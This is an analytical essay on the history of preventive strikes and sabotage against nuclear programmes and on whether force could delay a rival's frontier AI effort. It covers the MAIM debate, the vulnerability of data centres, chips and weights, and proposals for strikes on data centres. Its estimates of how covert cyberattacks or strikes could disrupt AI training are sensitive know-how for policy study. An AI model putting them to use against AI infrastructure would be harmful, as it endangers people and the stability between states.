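Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, and a follow-up study with Kreps examined 16 between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and one raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In 1991 American aircraft badly damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but left others untouched, partly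 because Washington did not know they existed or where they were.

According to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), there had been only two peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes by 2012. Israel carried out both, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It had already fought several wars against Arab coalitions that included the two countries.

Governments also planned attacks and then dropped them. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, and got no encouragement. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi once approved a strike that was called off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack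 each other's nuclear facilities. The United States came close to striking North Korea in 1994, before the two governments reached a deal.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if the two had a history of violent conflict and if the target was highly authoritarian. Every country without nuclear weapons that suffered an attack was undemocratic. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. That confirms the calculation, but the number of attacks is small, and many of them were against Iraq.

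In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. But Indian officials held back from attacking Kahuta partly because they expected other countries to condemn them, and President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he feared "severe blowback". Fear of these consequences may change individual decisions without explaining the overall pattern. The finding also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it does not show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack.

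### Iraq's reactor

Israel began its campaign against Iraq's Osirak reactor with covert acts. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, describes how Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory in 1979. They may also have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

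Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed an Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years. Any such estimate depends on how quickly the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for a bomb, which is about 5 kg even for the most advanced design. Estimates of the reactor's production rate at the time varied a great deal.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
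|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more sceptical, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years even if it evaded every inspection. Evading them would have been hard, because making enough plutonium for one bomb required moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians at the site every day. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped supplying it. Reiter concludes that the raid caused no substantial delay.

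The analyst Jeremy Tamsett, Reiter's main opponent, argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved so difficult to produce that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by then anyway, because its scientists had not solved the problems of designing one either.

Iraq tried harder to build nuclear weapons after the destruction of Osirak. Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear physicist from prison and soon put him to work on a secret weapons programme. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction, while it built new facilities where they would not look. The American government's Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms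 Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), likewise found that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq into a more clandestine enrichment programme by the mid-1980s.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* goes further. It concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also left Iraq with a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build one. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, before the raid, but his source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and former weapons inspectors have accused of exaggerating or lying. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, there was very little weapons work for the raid to delay. Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and the subsequent inspections stopped the larger programme that followed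 the raid.

Israel publicly took responsibility for the raid and defended it. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in response, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed far from the reactor.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft badly damaged a reactor that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more about the reactor, and never rebuilt it. Of the recorded attacks on nuclear programmes, this one caused the longest delay.

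Israel's 2007 strike in Syria also caused the least trouble. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which would have made it awkward to present the attack as grounds for war. Few foreign leaders criticised Israel, and Fuhrmann notes that some observers took this as a sign that other governments were secretly pleased.

Israel needed to destroy only one building in Iraq and one in Syria, and neither country was close to having a bomb. But Iraq rebuilt its nuclear effort on a far larger scale, and Syria did not. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, partly explains the difference. A country that has barely started may decide that replacing what it lost is too expensive, especially if foreign suppliers become wary. A country with more expertise can rebuild faster, and its officials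 and scientists have more reason to do so. Once a country has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel, an attack may even speed up its progress towards a bomb. Iraq also had oil money and experienced scientists, while Syria depended on North Korea and was in a civil war within four years of the strike.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's follow-up study found that the attacks that caused delays came well before the target was close to a bomb, but it describes such early attacks as the hardest to justify under international law. They are also the hardest to justify on the evidence, because a programme at that stage may never produce a weapon.

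### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged equipment at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant enriched uranium by spinning it very fast in machines called centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from inspection reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692.

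Iranian centrifuges normally broke at a rate of up to 10% a year. At that rate Iran would have lost about 870 a year, so it appears to have lost slightly more than a year's worth within a few months. In August 2010 the worst-hit part of the plant still had fewer working centrifuges than in November 2009. But the plant as a whole produced enriched uranium faster while the damage was occurring than before it, and kept up the higher rate for months. Output was still well below what the centrifuges should have produced, so Stuxnet may have kept it from growing more. Albright and his colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the losses.

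This is hard to convert into a delay in months. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported a later analysis in which the same experts called the effect significant but noted that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium.

In *A Cyber Disagreement*, Lucas Kello cites Stuxnet as evidence that cyber weapons are changing international politics, because they allow serious harm that falls short of war. Jon Lindsay thinks Stuxnet shows how limited they are. The operation took years of preparation and was part of a group of covert projects for which the American government reportedly authorised $300 million, not counting the intelligence agencies' existing staff and equipment. Stuxnet worked only while the Iranians did not know about it, so its designers deliberately limited the damage, wearing the plant down instead of wrecking it.

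Lindsay adds that secret weapons are useless for making threats, because a victim who learns of a weakness can repair it. In an earlier article on Stuxnet, Lindsay argues that cyberattacks give stronger states a small extra advantage and appeal most when deterrence is working, since a government that is afraid to bomb may still be willing to launch a cyberattack.

Iranian leaders admitted to limited damage and blamed "Westerners". Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. Iran expanded its programme but did not respond with open force. Sabotage continued. According to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, an explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and another explosion in April 2021 damaged centrifuges there.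 Within days of the second explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, far above the level used in power stations and close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons.

### The killing of scientists

Two political scientists have found nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction, according to Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. At least four countries did this, against nine national nuclear programmes.

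Attackers killed ten scientists from Iran's nuclear programme between 2007 and early 2025. The best known was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the programme's architect, who was killed in November 2020. Many people blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 more scientists during its air campaign, and this time it said so immediately.

Nobody has a good estimate of how long the killings of scientists delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Iran may have thousands of other nuclear specialists, and the two researchers doubt that killing individuals can stop a programme. They think it may strengthen domestic support for building a bomb, since governments can present dead scientists as martyrs. One of the men Israel killed in 2025, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and gone on to run Iran's atomic energy agency.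 Iran's programme was much more advanced in 2025 than in 2007, so the killings did not stop it, though it might have advanced faster without them.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In a 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested. Iran and Israel had never fought a war against each other, Iran had spread its facilities across many sites, and it might have others that nobody knew about.

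By 2025 much of this had changed. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that many expected to retaliate on Iran's behalf, and had destroyed air defences near important Iranian nuclear sites. Israel attacked once Iran was less able to hit back, which makes it harder to believe that attackers ignore the risk of retaliation.

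The Israeli campaign began on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined it nine days later. Estimates of the delay soon conflicted:

- President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites.
- A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months.
- The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several important sites.
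- In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years.
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iran might need years to replace a large enrichment plant but only months to start a small one, and a small one might be enough to make a bomb from uranium it had already enriched to 60%. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

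Iran responded in 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after 12 days. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After three months of war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). One reason was that the agency had little information, and Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that it had none about the uranium stockpile.

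In July Grossi told Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, that he believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites. By late October, when inspectors still could not get in, he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the facilities damaged in either year, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

The bombed sites have apparently been out of action for at least 16 months. The second attack makes it impossible to tell how long the first alone would have delayed Iran. It is also unclear whether Iran is trying harder, since it could be working at sites inspectors have never seen. Inspectors can no longer measure the stockpile that most worried the attackers, which they could do regularly before the strikes.

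Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection to the standard theory of preventive war fits this case well. The 2025 attack did not settle the dispute, and within nine months the United States and Israel were fighting a longer war with the same stated aim.

### How far the record applies to AI

A delay of a few months made little difference to nuclear programmes that ran for decades, but a delay of six months could erase the current American lead in AI. If an attack on an AI programme caused a delay comparable to the one Iran suffered in 2025, the delay would therefore be significant on both the lowest and the highest estimates of the damage to Iran.

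Lindsay's account of Stuxnet suggests that a six-month delay would be hard to achieve through sabotage. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden has to keep the damage small, but causing a six-month delay quickly probably requires damage that the victim will notice. AI companies also measure their training results constantly, so they might notice slow, unexplained setbacks sooner than Iran did.

An attack could provoke a greater effort in AI too, though probably in a different form from Iraq's. Iraq increased its nuclear spending 25-fold by Reiter's figures, and neither the United States nor China could increase its AI spending on a similar scale. Either government could instead take control of the work, move it to secret sites and cut back on safety testing. Foreign analysts would then lose the published tests and company reports they rely on today. As in Iraq and Iran, the attacker would know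 less about its rival's programme after the attack than before, making a mistaken second attack more likely.

Copied model weights are a rough AI equivalent of Iran's missing uranium. The stockpile was small compared with the plants that produced it, and the attackers could not be sure that bombing those plants would destroy it. Copied weights would be even harder to destroy. Nuclear programmes also have bottlenecks that AI may not share, such as dependence on a single reactor or on a supplier like France, which refused to rebuild Osirak.

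Secrecy probably made sabotage more common but each act less likely to start a war. Iran nearly always had a good idea of who was responsible, but as long as nobody admitted it, Iranian leaders could choose not to retaliate without looking weak. In the papers by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme: protect the programme, threaten to punish the attacker, or give the rival reasons to prefer peace. Threats work badly against covert attacks because the victim can avoid carrying them out. Israel still used open force after the sabotage, bombing Osirak two years after the sabotage in France and Iran about 15 years after Stuxnet.

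The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified fit an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and only China is authoritarian. But both have nuclear weapons, and every attack that caused a real delay was against a country that had none. Among the cases Fuhrmann describes, the only attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear site was Iraq's missile attack on Dimona in 1991, which missed. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, and decided against it.

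## Whether force could disable a rival's frontier AI effort

A frontier AI effort needs data centres, electricity, new chips, model weights, research knowledge and skilled people. The delay an attack would cause depends on how concentrated each of these is, how quickly the victim could replace what it lost, and whether copies exist elsewhere. The replacement times below are rough judgements.

| Part | How concentrated it is | How quickly the victim could replace it | Whether it can be copied |
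|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | A few companies own most of the compute, spread over many sites | Many months or years to rebuild, less if the work can move to another site | No |
| Electricity | Each site has its own connection to a large grid | Days to many months, depending on the damage | No |
| Chip supply | Very concentrated, with most of the best chips made in Taiwan | Years | No |
| Weights | A few companies hold the best models | Quickly from a backup, otherwise months of retraining | Yes |
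| Research knowledge | Mostly in a few companies, shared among many employees | A single attack would destroy little of it | Yes |
| People | A few companies employ most of the leading researchers | Years to train, though staff can move between companies | No |

### Where the compute is

The world's AI compute had reached the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimated that this hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

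Some of that compute is outside the United States, so ownership is only a rough guide to location. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* maps the 482 computing clusters in an Epoch AI database that have a known location and performance. The United States has 77.6% of their combined performance and China has 10.8%. The database has too little information to map another 304 clusters, so the true shares could be different. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also puts China's share at around 11%, but it measures computing capacity by power use. China's share of performance may be lower, because its own chips tend to use more electricity for the same work.

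The American effort therefore has few owners but is spread across many buildings. It also has a large reserve of computing power, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier companies. After an attack, the American government could order other companies to hand over some of their compute. Epoch AI expects the frontier companies to use a much larger share of AI compute within a few years, which may shrink this reserve.

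China has less compute to lose than the United States and would find it harder to replace, because of American export controls and the small output of its own chip industry. It would have less trouble finding electricity.

### Weights, knowledge and people

Backups protect weights from an attack on a data centre, but a spy could steal any of the copies. A company worried about theft may therefore keep very few, which makes the weights easier to destroy.

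An attack on data centres could slow an intelligence explosion even if the breakthrough model already existed and its weights survived. A company would still need a great deal of compute to run thousands of copies of the model as automated researchers.

Research knowledge is harder to destroy because it is spread across code, documents and the memories of many employees, and some of it is published. Killing scientists did not stop Iran's nuclear programme, and AI companies can replace lost staff by hiring from each other. As AI does more of the research, progress should depend less on any one person and more on compute.

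### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that sabotage is easy enough to deter any country from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The rivals would do so because the country might use superintelligence against them or lose control of it.

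The rivals would escalate from covert interference in training to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are very vulnerable. The data centres cost billions of dollars, and they are so large and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on better models.

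### The RAND reply

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

The first obstacle is the number of targets. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and either could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither government therefore has much reason to believe the other's threat to attack on that scale.

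A government would also need reliable intelligence about its rival's progress, and Mazarr doubts that such intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that MAIM depends on countries being able to watch each other's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

Even with good intelligence, there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

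The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, even if it were credible. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. The country would break even on average if the rival had a 90% chance of destroying the project, and would expect to gain at any lower probability.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion. Sabotage probably causes only delay, because engineers can restart from the last good version of a model. A threat strong enough to deter would therefore have to include wider punishment, which is much more dangerous. The paper also finds circular reasoning in the case for MAIM. Governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect each other's projects, but without inspections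 they may not know when to carry out the threat.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's answer

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to sabotage them anyway, and that discussing limits in advance and escalating in steps would make mistakes less likely.

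The threshold they name is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, long enough for a rival to act. MIRI objects that AI is taking over research gradually, so a country could approach the threshold without ever clearly crossing it. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's work, with people still involved, illustrates how unclear the line could be.

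Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. But that threat works because the punishment would be far worse than anything the attacker could gain, while disabling an AI project only takes away the gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it fails as a deterrent. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and if it carries on despite repeated warnings, its rivals learn how determined it is. This is a reasonable case for gradual pressure, but it does not answer the objection about hundreds of targets. They show that individual data centres are hard to protect but do not estimate how many an attacker would have to disable.

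### Delaney's three claims

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, separates MAIM as a forecast from MAIM as a recommendation. The forecast depends on three claims, for which Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will attack the American AI effort and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
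- If both of these are true, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Multiplying them is valid even though the claims are not independent, because the second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier claims.

Delaney's first two claims together give a 42% chance that China attacks and causes a delay of at least six months. That is very high compared with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that preventive war is unlikely, though Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The 60% in the second claim has to cover both China's decision to attack and the attack's success. If China were 75% likely to attack, for example, the attack would have to be 80% likely to cause a six-month delay. Given the difficulties that RAND and MIRI describe, 80% looks too high for covert sabotage, and China would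 be much less likely to launch open strikes.

Delaney's earlier, more sceptical article with Peter Wildeford, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. One difference, as Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it, is that a victim of sabotage may not know whom to blame. They respond that MAIM works by disabling projects and does not need anyone to retaliate. This is true for the attacker, but the victim could still retaliate against the wrong country.

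### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked commercial data centres in March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with it. Drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

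The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments.

AWS divides each region into several "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that back each other up. This protects customers from a fire or a local power cut. But as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains, Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual recovery plans failed.

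Recovery took much longer than AWS first expected:

- On 3 March, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery.
- In April, a disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline.
- On 30 April, AWS said that restoring its services in the Emirates would take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).
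- On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that it was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

A handful of drones disabled some data centres for more than six months, about as long as the current American lead in AI. But the attack did little harm to Amazon as a whole. Most customers moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Haranas reports that AWS earned $42.2 billion in the second quarter, a record pace, and that Amazon plans to invest $220 billion this year, mostly in new infrastructure.

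The comparison with an attack on a frontier AI effort is imperfect. Iranian drones can easily reach the two Gulf states, but Chinese drones cannot easily reach the American mainland. The danger of more strikes may also have slowed repairs, and a government that considered a data centre vital to national security would probably rebuild it faster. But a company training a frontier model needs a huge number of connected chips, and may find it harder than a bank would to move its work elsewhere.

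The attack also showed that a state can damage American computing without striking the United States, though AWS did not lose enough compute to slow American AI noticeably. If companies put more of their largest data centres abroad, attackers will have more to gain from hitting them there.

### Cyberattacks compared with physical attacks

No state is known to have carried out a large attack on a frontier AI effort. The estimates in this table are therefore judgements based on the Amazon case, the record of nuclear sabotage and the arguments about MAIM.

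| Type of attack | Likely delay to the whole effort | Chance of being blamed | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack on training | Days to weeks, or longer if nobody notices it | Suspicion likely, proof difficult | Low for one attack, higher if repeated |
| Cyberattack that damages equipment | Weeks, perhaps a few months | Suspicion very likely, proof possible | Moderate |
| Hidden physical sabotage of a few sites | Weeks to a few months | High if agents are caught | Moderate to high |
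| Open strikes on a few sites | A few months at most | Nearly certain | High, including a risk of nuclear war |
| Open strikes on most large sites | Six months or more | Nearly certain | Very high, with general war likely |

Developers would probably notice a cyberattack on training before it spoiled much work, as MIRI argues. Damage from a cyberattack on equipment is unlikely to spread to most of a country's compute, because companies use different kinds of hardware and can switch it off when something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, designed for a single plant, damaged only a small share of the machines there.

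Doubt about whether a model can be trusted might delay a rival longer than damage would. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The developer might then have to check or retrain the model before anyone trusted it with military work. This tactic would be less useful against a government desperate enough to use the model anyway.

States regularly carry out cyberattacks on each other, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's civilian AI projects would be unprecedented. Data centres serve hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as AI companies, so the victim could mistake an attack meant only to slow AI research for the start of a war. China's intercontinental missiles are mainly nuclear weapons, and American officers tracking one would not know for certain what it carried.

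### How much time an attack could buy

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and the amount doubles every year. Without an attack, it would have 200 after 12 months. If an attack destroys half its compute but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country will have 100 × 2^t − 50 units after t years. It gets back to 100 in seven months and reaches 200 about four months late.

The table shows the delay in reaching 200 for attacks of different sizes. In the last column, the attacker also stops all deliveries of new chips for a year.

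| Compute destroyed | Delay if chips keep arriving | Delay if deliveries also stop for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 month | 13 months |
| 25% | 2 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 16 months |
| 83% | 6 months | 18 months |

A country six months behind would therefore have to destroy about five sixths of the leader's compute in one attack to erase the lead. For China, that would mean hitting most of the large data centres in the United States, which the RAND researchers consider impossible without nuclear weapons. Stopping the supply of chips would do far more, but most of the chip plants are in Taiwan, and attacking them could start a war over the island.

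The model assumes that the victim has buildings and electricity ready for its new chips and can quickly move frontier research to any compute that survives. If it can't move the research quickly, the delay will be longer, and a well-timed attack on the few sites able to train the largest models could set it back several months without destroying most of its compute. The delay will be shorter if researchers find ways to make progress with less compute, which they would have good reason to do.

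An American attack on China would probably achieve more than a Chinese attack on the United States. China has about a seventh as much mapped compute, so if data centres were the same size in both countries, it would have about a seventh as many. It would also struggle to replace the chips. Even a two-month delay would lengthen the American lead, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the country with AGI is more likely to attack. China could still retaliate by striking American data centres or using nuclear weapons, and the American strikes might not destroy any of the weights China had already copied.

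Covert sabotage is the more likely choice for either country, since it might gain weeks or a few months with much less danger of war. If China were six months behind, that would rarely be enough for it to catch up. China would have to repeat the sabotage, and each new attack would give American investigators more evidence of who was responsible.

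## Proposals to use force against AI development

Some writers ask governments to prepare to attack AI projects, including with air strikes. Some of them want to stop a rival country from getting AGI first, while others want to stop anyone, including their own country, from building an AI that humanity could not control.

### Stokes and the CNAS report

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. His list of recommendations does not mention air strikes. It includes an exercise on stopping China, preparations to steal Chinese technology, a system for tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

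He goes further when he discusses a surprise breakthrough that brings China close to AGI or gives it AGI first. He writes that the United States should then consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, and that it might even strike before China had AGI.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such an attack. They would also have to work out which buildings to hit, which weapons to use, and how likely the strikes were to start a general war. He wants planning to start now, but proposes strikes only as an option in a scenario that has not happened.

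Stokes says that a country that is behind could use infiltrators or hackers to sabotage the leader's AGI, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). But he warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China.

It would be hard to know when to carry out such a plan. Stokes describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. He concedes that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct, visible moment. American officials might then order a strike just before China gets AGI, based on evidence no better than the photographs of Baotou and Lanzhou that misled analysts in 1964.

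The press reaction was mostly hostile. Wilkins mocked the idea. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that bombing data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, also records wide criticism.

Chinese-language media were angrier. Huaqiao's *"Extremely Reckless"* (2026), a commentary also run by the Shanghai news site Guancha, acknowledges that a think tank does not make American policy. But it argues that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere, and that competition over technology does not justify war. Kankan News' *Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centres Shows America Is Anxious* (2026) presents the idea as a sign of American weakness. Guancha's headline says the think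 tank proposed an attack, which overstates what Stokes asked for, though a Chinese official would have reason to worry about the planning too.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In March 2023 he responded in TIME magazine to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces.

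Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposed ban, participating countries would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the ban built a large computing cluster, he wrote, they should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, but he replied that he meant conventional ones.

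Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a similar case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would make it illegal to have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country built a dangerous data centre anyway, the major powers would try diplomacy first and, if that failed, would sabotage or destroy it, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

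Stokes would have no reason to attack if the United States got AGI first, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would want the American project stopped as well. A government that bombed Chinese data centres while its own companies kept developing AI would therefore find it hard to persuade anyone that it was trying to save humanity.

### Protective Actions in MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI researchers turned this position into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. It would ban any training run using more than 10^24 calculations. Training DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Anyone with computing power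 equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. Members could sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips, disable facilities or use military force to destroy AI hardware. The article also covers countries that never joined.

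Scher and colleagues include several safeguards:

- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- The attacker may not use the operation to take territory, overthrow a government or seize resources.
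- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- The Executive Council reviews every attack and can call for sanctions if a member abuses the article.

Members also agree not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. To settle doubts before anyone uses force, an accused member must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders an inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours.

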